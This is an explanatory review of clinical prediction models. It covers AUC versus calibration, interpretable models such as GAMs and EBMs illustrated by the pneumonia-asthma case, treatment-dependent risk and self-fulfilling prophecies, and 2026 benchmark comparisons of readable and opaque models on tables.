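# Model performance, intelligibility and calibrated confidence in healthcare prediction

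## What performance, intelligibility and calibrated confidence mean

Prediction models in healthcare estimate the likelihood that a patient has a disease or will later have an outcome such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. Some are short enough to fit on a card, while others have so many interacting parts that nobody can follow how they reach a result. Since the 1990s, researchers and clinicians have argued about how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a model that people can understand. Another safeguard is to give each prediction a number showing how far to trust it, which helps only if those numbers match what happens to patients. Discussions of both safeguards rely on a few terms that authors use loosely.

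### From a patient's record to a probability

Ordish and Hall (2020) explain in *Black box medicine and transparency*, a report for the Wellcome Trust, that developers train a machine learning model rather than write its rules by hand. The developers collect records of past patients whose outcomes they know, choose the inputs (age, blood pressure, a laboratory value, the pixels of a scan) and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes closely. The finished model takes the same inputs from a new patient and returns a number between 0 and 1.

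*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reprints a criminal justice score that an algorithm learned from data. The score estimates a released prisoner's chance of being arrested within three years. Five facts about age and past arrests each add or subtract one point, so the total runs from −1 to 4. A table converts the total into a risk: 11.9% for −1, 26.9% for 0, 50% for 1, and so on up to 95.3% for 4. These figures lie on the logistic curve, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), and each extra point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7. Physicians have built hundreds of such scores for medical use. Logistic regression, the traditional statistical method for this work, does the same thing with finer weights. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through the curve.

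Newer methods replace the single sum. A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Boosted trees add together many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with each layer feeding the next; a "deep" network has many layers.

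To turn a predicted probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the probability at or above which a patient gets the treatment or the extra test. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when the probability reaches 10%. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a surgeon who adopts this threshold accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, choosing a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per true case. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 false alarms per cancer, to 40%, which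 means accepting up to three for every two cancers.

That is a wide range, and more data about the model would not narrow it, because the clinicians disagree about how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with a missed cancer. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reject letting software pick the threshold with the best statistical score. The usual formula gives a gain in detecting the sick the same weight as an equal gain in clearing the healthy, and in medicine the two are almost never equally valuable.

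### Ranking patients and getting the number right

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve", sometimes AUROC). If every patient with the outcome is paired with every patient without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the patient with the outcome the higher probability, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women.

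Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the condition (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell sick patients from healthy ones. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a model that gives every patient the same risk. Suppose that 20 in 100 patients at a clinic have a disease, and that the model ignores their records and gives everyone a risk of 20%. Its calibration is perfect, because exactly 20% of the patients given that risk have the disease. But its AUC is 0.5, because every pair of one sick and one healthy patient is tied, and doctors learn nothing about any individual patient. A model can also separate the two groups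 perfectly and be badly calibrated. If it gives every sick patient a risk just above 50% and every healthy patient a risk just below 50%, its AUC is 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong for all of them.

The AUC cannot detect this second failure because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

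*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) compares five models for chronic kidney disease, all of which reached an AUC of 1.00 on the same 61 test patients. The logistic regression still raised a false alarm for 14 of the 23 people without the disease (counts calculated from the rates in the paper), apparently because its probabilities were too high for patients overall and most of them exceeded the threshold. This shows that a model can have a perfect AUC and a bad decision rule, although results from 61 patients on an easy benchmark are no basis for ranking the methods.

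Researchers tested two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. A health service that chose by AUC alone would have picked Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues described this case in 2019 and noted that studies check calibration far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, still names calibration as the measure that machine learning studies across medicine most often leave out.

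### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

An intelligible model, which many authors call "interpretable", is one that a person can read directly to see how it makes its predictions. The points score above is intelligible, and so is another of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can check the whole model in a minute and dispute any rule in it.

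Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that intelligibility depends on a model's size as well as its method, so it is a mistake to count all trees and linear models as readable and all neural networks as unreadable. On his strictest test, a person should be able to take a patient's data and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A tree with thousands of branches or a linear model with thousands of inputs fails that test, and a compact neural network might come closer to passing. A looser test asks only that each part of the model have a plain meaning, but that meaning can depend on what else the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes signs of old age or weak immunity, so someone who read that weight in isolation could conclude that vaccines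 cause flu.

Interpretability still has no settled definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls it "an ill-defined concept", and Rudin thinks no single definition could serve every field. A rough definition is enough for the cases that follow: a model is interpretable if the people responsible for it could find a mistake in it by reading it.

An opaque model, or "black box", is one whose workings people cannot follow, whether because of complexity or secrecy. A deep network can be too complex to follow even when all its weights are public, because its behaviour comes from a vast number of small calculations acting together. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin believes, based on the tool's documentation, that people could understand COMPAS if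 the company published it, whereas publishing a deep network does very little to make it understandable. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, adds technical illiteracy as a third cause of opacity, since a formula that is clear to a statistician may not be clear to the nurse who has to act on it.

When a model is opaque, developers often use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its output. This may be a heat map that highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, or a statement of the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed the answer. Rudin's main objection is that these explanations are not the model itself. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the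 time, the user cannot tell whether the current patient is in the other 10%. Heat maps are also limited because they show where the influential pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

Post-hoc explanations may still be useful. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, point out that opaque models have become standard for images and text, where refusing them may mean having no good model, and that even a model with a readable form can produce reasoning too tangled for a patient to use. Lipton also observes that people's explanations of their own decisions are post-hoc, since nobody can inspect the mechanism in their own head. Doctors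 give such explanations every day, but a colleague can question them further, which isn't possible with a heat map.

### The supposed trade-off

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the conventional view that models must trade accuracy against intelligibility. Boosted trees, random forests and neural networks tend to be the most accurate models, but people usually cannot understand them. Logistic regression and single decision trees are easier to understand but often significantly less accurate. On this view, choosing an intelligible model in medicine means accepting more wrong predictions about patients. Researchers have faced this choice at least since the 1990s, when a pneumonia project set aside its most accurate neural network because the researchers could not tell what it had learned.

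Gunning and Aha (2019) describe the same "inherent tension" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, their account of a research programme at the American defence agency. They illustrate it with a graph that has deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. They call the graph "notional". Rudin criticises an earlier version because its axes have no units and no experiment produced its curve. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference in accuracy to intelligibility.

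Her positive claim is narrower than her title suggests. She finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age or blood pressure. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Because her team could read the models, they discovered errors in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had. This is one researcher's experience, though a long one, and she concedes that deep learning has brought large gains for images. Imrie and colleagues take a middle position, that opaque models have also done better in some other settings, but "far from always". Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model and for which kinds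 of data, and only comparisons on real data can answer that.

### Why one patient needs more than a good average

Accuracy and AUC measure a model's performance over many people. A doctor who knows that a model is right 95 times in 100 still doesn't know whether its prediction for the current patient is one of the five errors. Lipton makes a general point about trust, that people care about how often a model is right and also "for which examples it is right". Handing work over to a model may make care no worse if the model fails only on cases that doctors also find hard, but someone has to keep checking its predictions if it fails on cases that any doctor would get right.

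A confidence score, which gives the probability that a single prediction is right, is meant to help with this. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to its predictions for 90 of 100 patients and 60% to the other ten. If those scores are calibrated, about 95 predictions will be right, and about four of the five errors will be among the ten low-confidence predictions. A doctor who rechecks only those ten has a good chance of catching most of the errors. A model that assigned 95% to every prediction would be just as accurate and well calibrated, but the doctor would not know which predictions to recheck. The average-risk model has the same problem. A useful confidence score must therefore both match the observed frequencies and separate the safe predictions from the doubtful ones.

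Even a well-calibrated risk describes a group of patients rather than each individual. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call it utopian to expect a model's risks to be correct for every combination of patient characteristics. For example, if a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk and 20% of them have the outcome, that risk may still be too low for those who have a rare second illness.

Outcome uncertainty ("aleatoric") is the doubt that remains even when a patient's true risk is known. If that risk is 20%, nobody can tell whether this patient will be one of the 20 in 100 who have the outcome. Model uncertainty ("epistemic") is doubt about the 20% itself. It can arise when the training data included few patients like this one, and more or better data would reduce it.

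## Predicting death from pneumonia: an accurate network that was never used

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their project, Cost-Effective HealthCare, aimed mainly to save money, because a hospital stay for pneumonia cost at least 18 times as much as home treatment. Home treatment also had a medical advantage, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. A model would estimate each patient's probability of death, and doctors would admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

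The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of only about 1% among the patients a model classified as low-risk. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model meets this standard. One version of its rule-based model classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but only because it classified almost everyone as low-risk, and 422 of those low-risk patients died. Another version, which counted a missed death as 30 times worse than an unnecessary admission, classified only 44.6% of patients correctly. It classified 1,521 patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' standard.

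### A small lead on one set of records, a large one on another

The project's first set of records covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 10.86% died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight models, including a neural network with about 600 weights, on 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. They then compared death rates among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. The rates for the different models were within one percentage point of each other, whether the comparison used the safest 10% of patients or the safest 60%. The researchers estimated that distinguishing logistic regression from any of the other models would take at least 27,000 patients, and in some comparisons more than two million. According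 to Caruana and colleagues, the best neural networks had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these records.

The second set was smaller and richer, with 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of them outpatients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to predict death within 30 days, severe complications and certain emergencies that led to intensive care. The best of its 11 models was a neural network that learned to predict several related outcomes at once, a technique called multitask learning. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the networks on this set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

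That is a large loss of accuracy. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2005 that for a disease as common and costly as pneumonia, even small gains in prediction would probably improve care significantly, so researchers should look for the best-performing model. But the project team had already decided not to try its networks on patients.

### The asthma rule

The network was never used because of a rule that a different program had found. The project's rule learner produced rules that anyone could read, such as one that put patients under 23 at low risk if their blood oxygen level was above a certain value. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, recalls that one night the program produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

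Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. The team asked the project's doctors about the rule, and they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often sending them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

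So the rule was true of the records, but the project's aim was to identify patients who didn't need to be admitted to hospital. A model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk might have led doctors to send them home without the care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive.

The networks had trained on the same records, so the team assumed they had learned the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs. The team could have retrained the networks without the asthmatic patients, removed the asthma input, or relabelled the asthmatic patients as deaths to offset the effect of their care, though relabelling would have confused care with death. The team rejected the networks anyway because they might have had similar faults that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and survive unusually often, and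 a network could have learned to classify them as low-risk, which would have led to them being sent home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that a person could see and change to zero or a positive number. The team therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

The story depends largely on Caruana's later accounts. The 1995 paper by Ambrosino and colleagues does not include the asthma rule. The pattern is easier to confirm, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015 in the 14,199 records from the 1980s, using a model they could read.

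### A model made of curves

That model was a generalised additive model, or GAM. Its equation is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p̂. The function g turns that probability into log odds, ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline, and each f is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into a number of points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Allowing f to bend lets the model follow the data more closely. For example, in the pneumonia model, the risk from age is flat up to 50, climbs slowly to about 66, rises steeply to 90 and then levels off.

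A GAM cannot represent two inputs that matter in combination, so a GA2M adds terms for selected pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pair as a coloured grid. The grid for age and cancer shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. The fitting program first builds the best GAM, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the GAM's remaining error they explain. It keeps as many pairs as improve predictions on held-out data. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, which form 1,035 possible pairs. The program kept ten of them, so the model has 56 terms in all.

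The model scores a patient by looking up one number per term and adding them. The patient below is an invented 45-year-old with asthma who is breathing fast. The baseline and age score are close to the published ones, and the other scores are made up.

| Term | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.25 | −2.45 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | −2.85 |
| 32 breaths a minute | +0.15 | −2.70 |
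| Normal blood urea | −0.20 | −2.90 |
| Age and breathing rate together | −0.05 | −2.95 |
| The other 51 terms | −0.15 | −3.10 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(3.10)) converts the total into a 4.3% probability of death. A hospital that sends home everyone below 5% would send this patient home.

An editor can change that in two ways. Deleting the asthma term sets its contribution to zero, so the total becomes −2.70 and the risk 6.3%. Redrawing the term so that asthma adds 0.40 points brings the total to −2.30 and the risk to 9.1%. Either edit puts the patient above the cut-off and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Caruana and colleagues centre every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

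Deleting the asthma term after training is different from removing asthma from the data beforehand, which Caruana says does not solve the problem. When two inputs are correlated, retraining without one changes the curve of the other. Wheezing, for instance, could take on part of asthma's misleading effect, which would then be much harder to find.

The corrected value for asthma has to come from medical judgement, since the hospital records contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's test AUC slightly, and anyone choosing models by AUC would then favour the uncorrected version.

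### What the readable model gave up

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with the usual alternatives on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The readmission data had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 inputs for each. These are the AUCs:

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
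|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC on pneumonia and practically tied with boosting on readmission. The order means little, because the figures have no margins of error and the pneumonia results all lie within 0.015 of each other, but the readable model lost no measurable accuracy on either task. The table leaves out the 1990s networks, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them level with the GA2M, and Caruana also describes the two as equally accurate. If the project had had this method in the 1990s, it might not have needed to choose between accuracy and a model it could read, at least on the larger set of records. Two tasks from one research group are too few to establish how far this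 holds elsewhere, but later benchmarks have tested it on many more data sets.

Part of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from its curves. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided measurements such as age into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its lead.

The odd shape of the heart rate curve also led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored every normal rate as zero, the same code it used for missing values. An opaque model would have trained on those zeros too, and nobody would have had a reason to check them.

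### Who notices the odd term

Reading a model helps only if the reader notices what is wrong with it. The asthma rule was easy to notice because it contradicted what every doctor on the project believed. The team missed other patterns of the same kind. The 2015 model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. In 2017 Caruana added heart disease to these conditions. He believes that the old network had also learned some of these patterns, but nobody in the 1990s thought to ask about them because the rule learner had produced no rules for them.

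A fault is harder to spot when a term has the right sign but is too small. Suppose a disease triples the odds of death for patients at home, while good hospital care reduces the increase to a tenth. The model's graph would show a slight rise in risk. A doctor would expect a rise and move on to the next graph, and the model would still understate the danger of sending these patients home. Caruana and colleagues did not test how reliably doctors spot either kind of fault.

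The amount of reading is also a problem. A careful team can read 56 graphs, but the readmission model has 4,456 terms. For models of that size, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, or listing them for one patient from the term that raises the risk most to the term that lowers it most. Their examples show the top six terms for each patient. This list is a good way to explain why a patient is at high risk, but a faulty term that lowers the risk, like the one for asthma, would be at the bottom.

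Doctors on a ward are unlikely to inspect the model themselves. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that many end users never want to look at the model and would rather have a red, yellow or green light. Developers and clinicians therefore have to inspect it earlier, while they can still change its terms.

The 1990s team could also have found the problem without reading any model. Ambrosino and colleagues noted in their 1995 paper's list of limitations that their records contained only hospital patients, so using a model trained on them required assuming that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. That assumption applies to asthma, chest pain, pregnancy and anything else that changes how a hospital treats someone. The readable terms were still useful for identifying which patients were in danger, which the assumption alone doesn't show.

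### Right about current care, wrong about changing it

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not have caught the asthma fault. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 asthmatic patients with pneumonia die in hospital. A model that gives each patient a 5% risk of death is calibrated, and 95% confidence that any one of them will survive is justified. If 150 of the same patients would have died at home, the hospital records would not show it. More records of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise. The uncertainty that matters here is about the risk of death without hospital care, which the model does not estimate.

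Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the probability the model estimates the risk "under current care". It is the probability of death given what is known about the patient, P(death | x), when doctors treat patients as they did in the records. Deciding whether to send someone home requires P(death | x, do(home)), where "do" means that somebody sets the treatment instead of observing which treatment the patient received. The two probabilities differ whenever doctors chose treatments for reasons related to the outcome, which is nearly always the case. Van Geloven and colleagues quote a 1987 warning that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action".

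The confusion is still common. British general practitioners use QRISK3, which predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk, to decide who should start statins. Its developers ignored the statins that patients started during follow-up, so some people may look low-risk because similar patients later took the drug.

Adding the treatment to the model as another input does not fix this. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss PREDICT, a cardiovascular model from New Zealand that includes treatment as an input. It estimates a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine, but 8% if the same woman is entered as not taking it. Doctors probably prescribed the medicine to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not included in the model. The lower estimate is therefore no reason for her to stop taking the medicine. The project's second set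 of records, which includes outpatients, has a similar weakness, since doctors would normally have chosen the milder cases to treat at home.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, asked what happens to a model's measured performance once doctors act on it. In their deliberately simple mathematical setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature. Doctors treat either everybody or nobody before they use the model, and only patients above a risk threshold afterwards. They call a model harmful if some group does worse once doctors use it, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

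Some models are both. In their example, a medical centre wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves it for those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are predicted to die soon and no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the AUC goes up. Anyone monitoring the AUC would call the model a success. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If hospitals deny ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts low survival, their survival may get worse, and a hospital that keeps following the model may never find out that improved technology could have saved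 some of them.

The pneumonia model's failure would have been more visible. All the patients in the records were in hospital, but under the plan only high-risk patients would be. Asthmatic patients sent home would have died more often despite their low predicted risks, so the AUC would have fallen. Monitoring could have detected this, but only after the deaths. Someone would still have had to work out why the AUC fell, because it can also fall when a model helps patients. For example, if nobody used to receive an effective drug and a model now directs it to high-risk patients, fewer of them fall ill, which lowers the AUC.

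Calibration has the same problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference. A model that improves care therefore loses its calibration. The pneumonia records fit the assumptions only roughly, since some patients in hospital received intensive care and others did not, but the same reasoning applies. If sending asthmatic patients home changes how many of them die, a predicted risk that matched their old death rate will no longer be accurate.

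A well-informed doctor can make up for some of this. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts two months of survival for a cancer patient. Heavy treatment might still help this patient if those in the training data received minimal treatment, but palliative care is probably kinder if they all received the heaviest treatment available. The doctor therefore has to know how the earlier patients were treated. In the paper's simulations, which use a simple linear model, one wrong belief held by an otherwise perfectly rational doctor was enough to make outcomes worse than with no model.

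Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to say which treatment decision a model is for and to predict the risk under each option. Randomised trials provide the cleanest data for this, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Researchers can also use ordinary records if they can account for why doctors treated some patients and not others, which is a strong assumption. To find out whether a finished model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Cooper and colleagues had already written in 1997 that predictions about who could safely go home needed careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

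## Benchmarks on patient records and other tables: what intelligibility costs in accuracy

On the larger set of pneumonia records, a readable model was as accurate as the opaque ones. Rudin thinks this is usual, and argued in a 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper that high-stakes decisions based on tables of meaningful inputs rarely need an opaque model. Researchers have since compared the two kinds of model on many more tables, and the results of the newest opaque models have weakened her case.

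### Why a simple model probably exists

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that predict about as well as the best one. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(f) is the error of a model f, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error a user will accept, the set is

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

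For example, if the best model has an AUC of 0.85 and a hospital will accept a loss of 0.01, every model with an AUC of at least 0.84 belongs to the set.

Hospitals have a limited number of records, and outcomes depend partly on things that aren't recorded, so many different models fit the data about equally well. If this set of models is large and their predictions vary, a simple function can probably imitate at least one of them closely, and so fit the data about as well. The first pneumonia data set is consistent with this, since its neural network and logistic regression performed almost identically.

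Rudin's argument gives a reason to expect readable models but does not prove that they exist. It assumes that the set of models with near-best accuracy is large, which is more likely when outcomes are hard to predict. Even the best model often errs about who will die of pneumonia, so many others can come close to it. The right answer for a handwritten digit is rarely in doubt, and few models may come close to the best one. The argument also does not provide a way to find the simple model, and Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and can require expert knowledge of the subject.

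Choosing ε is another difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable for patients. The set also depends on the best model available, so an unchanged readable model can drop out when someone develops a more accurate opaque one.

Rudin considers a rule that would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Both rules require comparing the two kinds of model on real data.

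### The evidence on her side

The best-known medical comparison, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou et al., 2019), covers 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning did better in the other 137, where weaknesses in the study design could have favoured it. The review covers an earlier generation of methods, mainly decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

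Logistic regression fits only straight lines, so it is a weak standard for judging readable models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM, the sum of curves used on the pneumonia records, with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets. To make the comparison fair, they searched for the best settings for each method, running 68,500 models in total. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and intelligibility for tables, meaning that a readable model need not be less accurate, though it may be. They first released these results in September 2024, before the opaque models that now lead the rankings came out.

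*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 12 kinds of readable model on 216 real data sets. They include older kinds, such as linear models and small decision trees, and newer ones, such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM, a common version of the GA2M) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. When the task was to predict a quantity, such as length of stay, EBMs and symbolic regression were usually the most accurate, and measurable features of a data set helped to predict which method would be most accurate.

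When the study's task was to predict a yes or no, the best method varied from one data set to the next, and the same features gave no useful guidance on which to choose. Most of the clinical predictions discussed so far are of this kind, so a hospital would have to try several readable models on its own records. This can take time, because the methods that search most extensively for a small model took much longer to train. The researchers also deleted columns with many gaps and any rows that still had missing values, which makes the data tidier than most patient records.

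### Models that learn from artificial tables

The opaque models that now lead the rankings are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) describes how a typical one learns. A program generates a random web of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and turns some of the results into the columns of a table, one of which is the outcome. The program hides the outcome in some rows, and the neural network learns to fill it in from the other rows. After training on enough artificial tables, the network can do the same with a real one.

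A hospital using such a model gives it the records of past patients with their outcomes, adds the new patient's record, and gets back a probability, without fitting anything to its own data. One leading model has 220 million parameters and can take in a million rows, according to its developer's report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

This process doesn't produce a curve for age that a doctor could inspect. Each prediction depends on the network's fixed weights and on all the past patient records supplied as input. If asthmatic patients rarely died in those records, the network would probably give the next asthmatic patient a low risk, and it has no separate asthma term that anyone could correct.

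### The rankings in October 2026

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that compares methods for tables. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial tasks, very small tables and data with quality problems. For most methods, they tried about 200 settings and also tested a weighted average of several versions, which they call "tuned and ensembled". In their first results, boosted trees still performed well, and foundation models did best on the smaller data sets.

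Developers can submit new models, and the order has changed since then. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. They built one of those entries themselves, but it is not in this selection:

| Method | Can a person read it? | Elo rating | Error gap, all 51 data sets | Error gap, 38 classification | Error gap, 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
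| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | 1859 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1359 | 17.8% | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| EBM | Yes | 1254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear models | Yes | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The first two methods ran with default settings, and the other three are the tuned and ensembled versions. Classification means predicting a category, such as died or survived, and regression means predicting a quantity.

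Elo ratings come from chess. The benchmark treats each data set as a match between two methods, which the one with the smaller error wins. A method rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. By this formula, the EBM should lose to XGBoost on about 65% of data sets and to TabPFN-3.5 on about 97%.

Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much. A method that beat another by 0.001 of AUC on every data set would get a far higher rating, although the difference would probably not matter to patients. The error gap is more useful here because it measures the size of the difference. For the method in each row, it gives the percentage by which the best method's error was lower on each data set, averaged across data sets.

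For yes-or-no predictions, the benchmark measures error as 1 − AUC, so these percentages can be converted into AUCs. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on some data set and each method had exactly its average classification gap, the best method's error would be 22.1% below the EBM's 0.20, or about 0.156. XGBoost would then have an AUC of about 0.805, TabPFN-3.5 0.83, Kumo-Tabular 0.835 and the linear model 0.77. This conversion is rough because the gaps vary between data sets and some of the tasks have more than two categories.

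So the EBM is only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, at least in classification. This agrees with Kruschel and colleagues and with the pneumonia and readmission results. In the example, its AUC is about 0.03 lower than that of the best pretrained models, a larger gap than the 0.02 between the neural networks and logistic regression on the first pneumonia records. If a hospital is willing to lose 0.01, the EBM is in the Rashomon set when XGBoost is the best model available, but not when Kumo-Tabular is. The gap is wider for regression.

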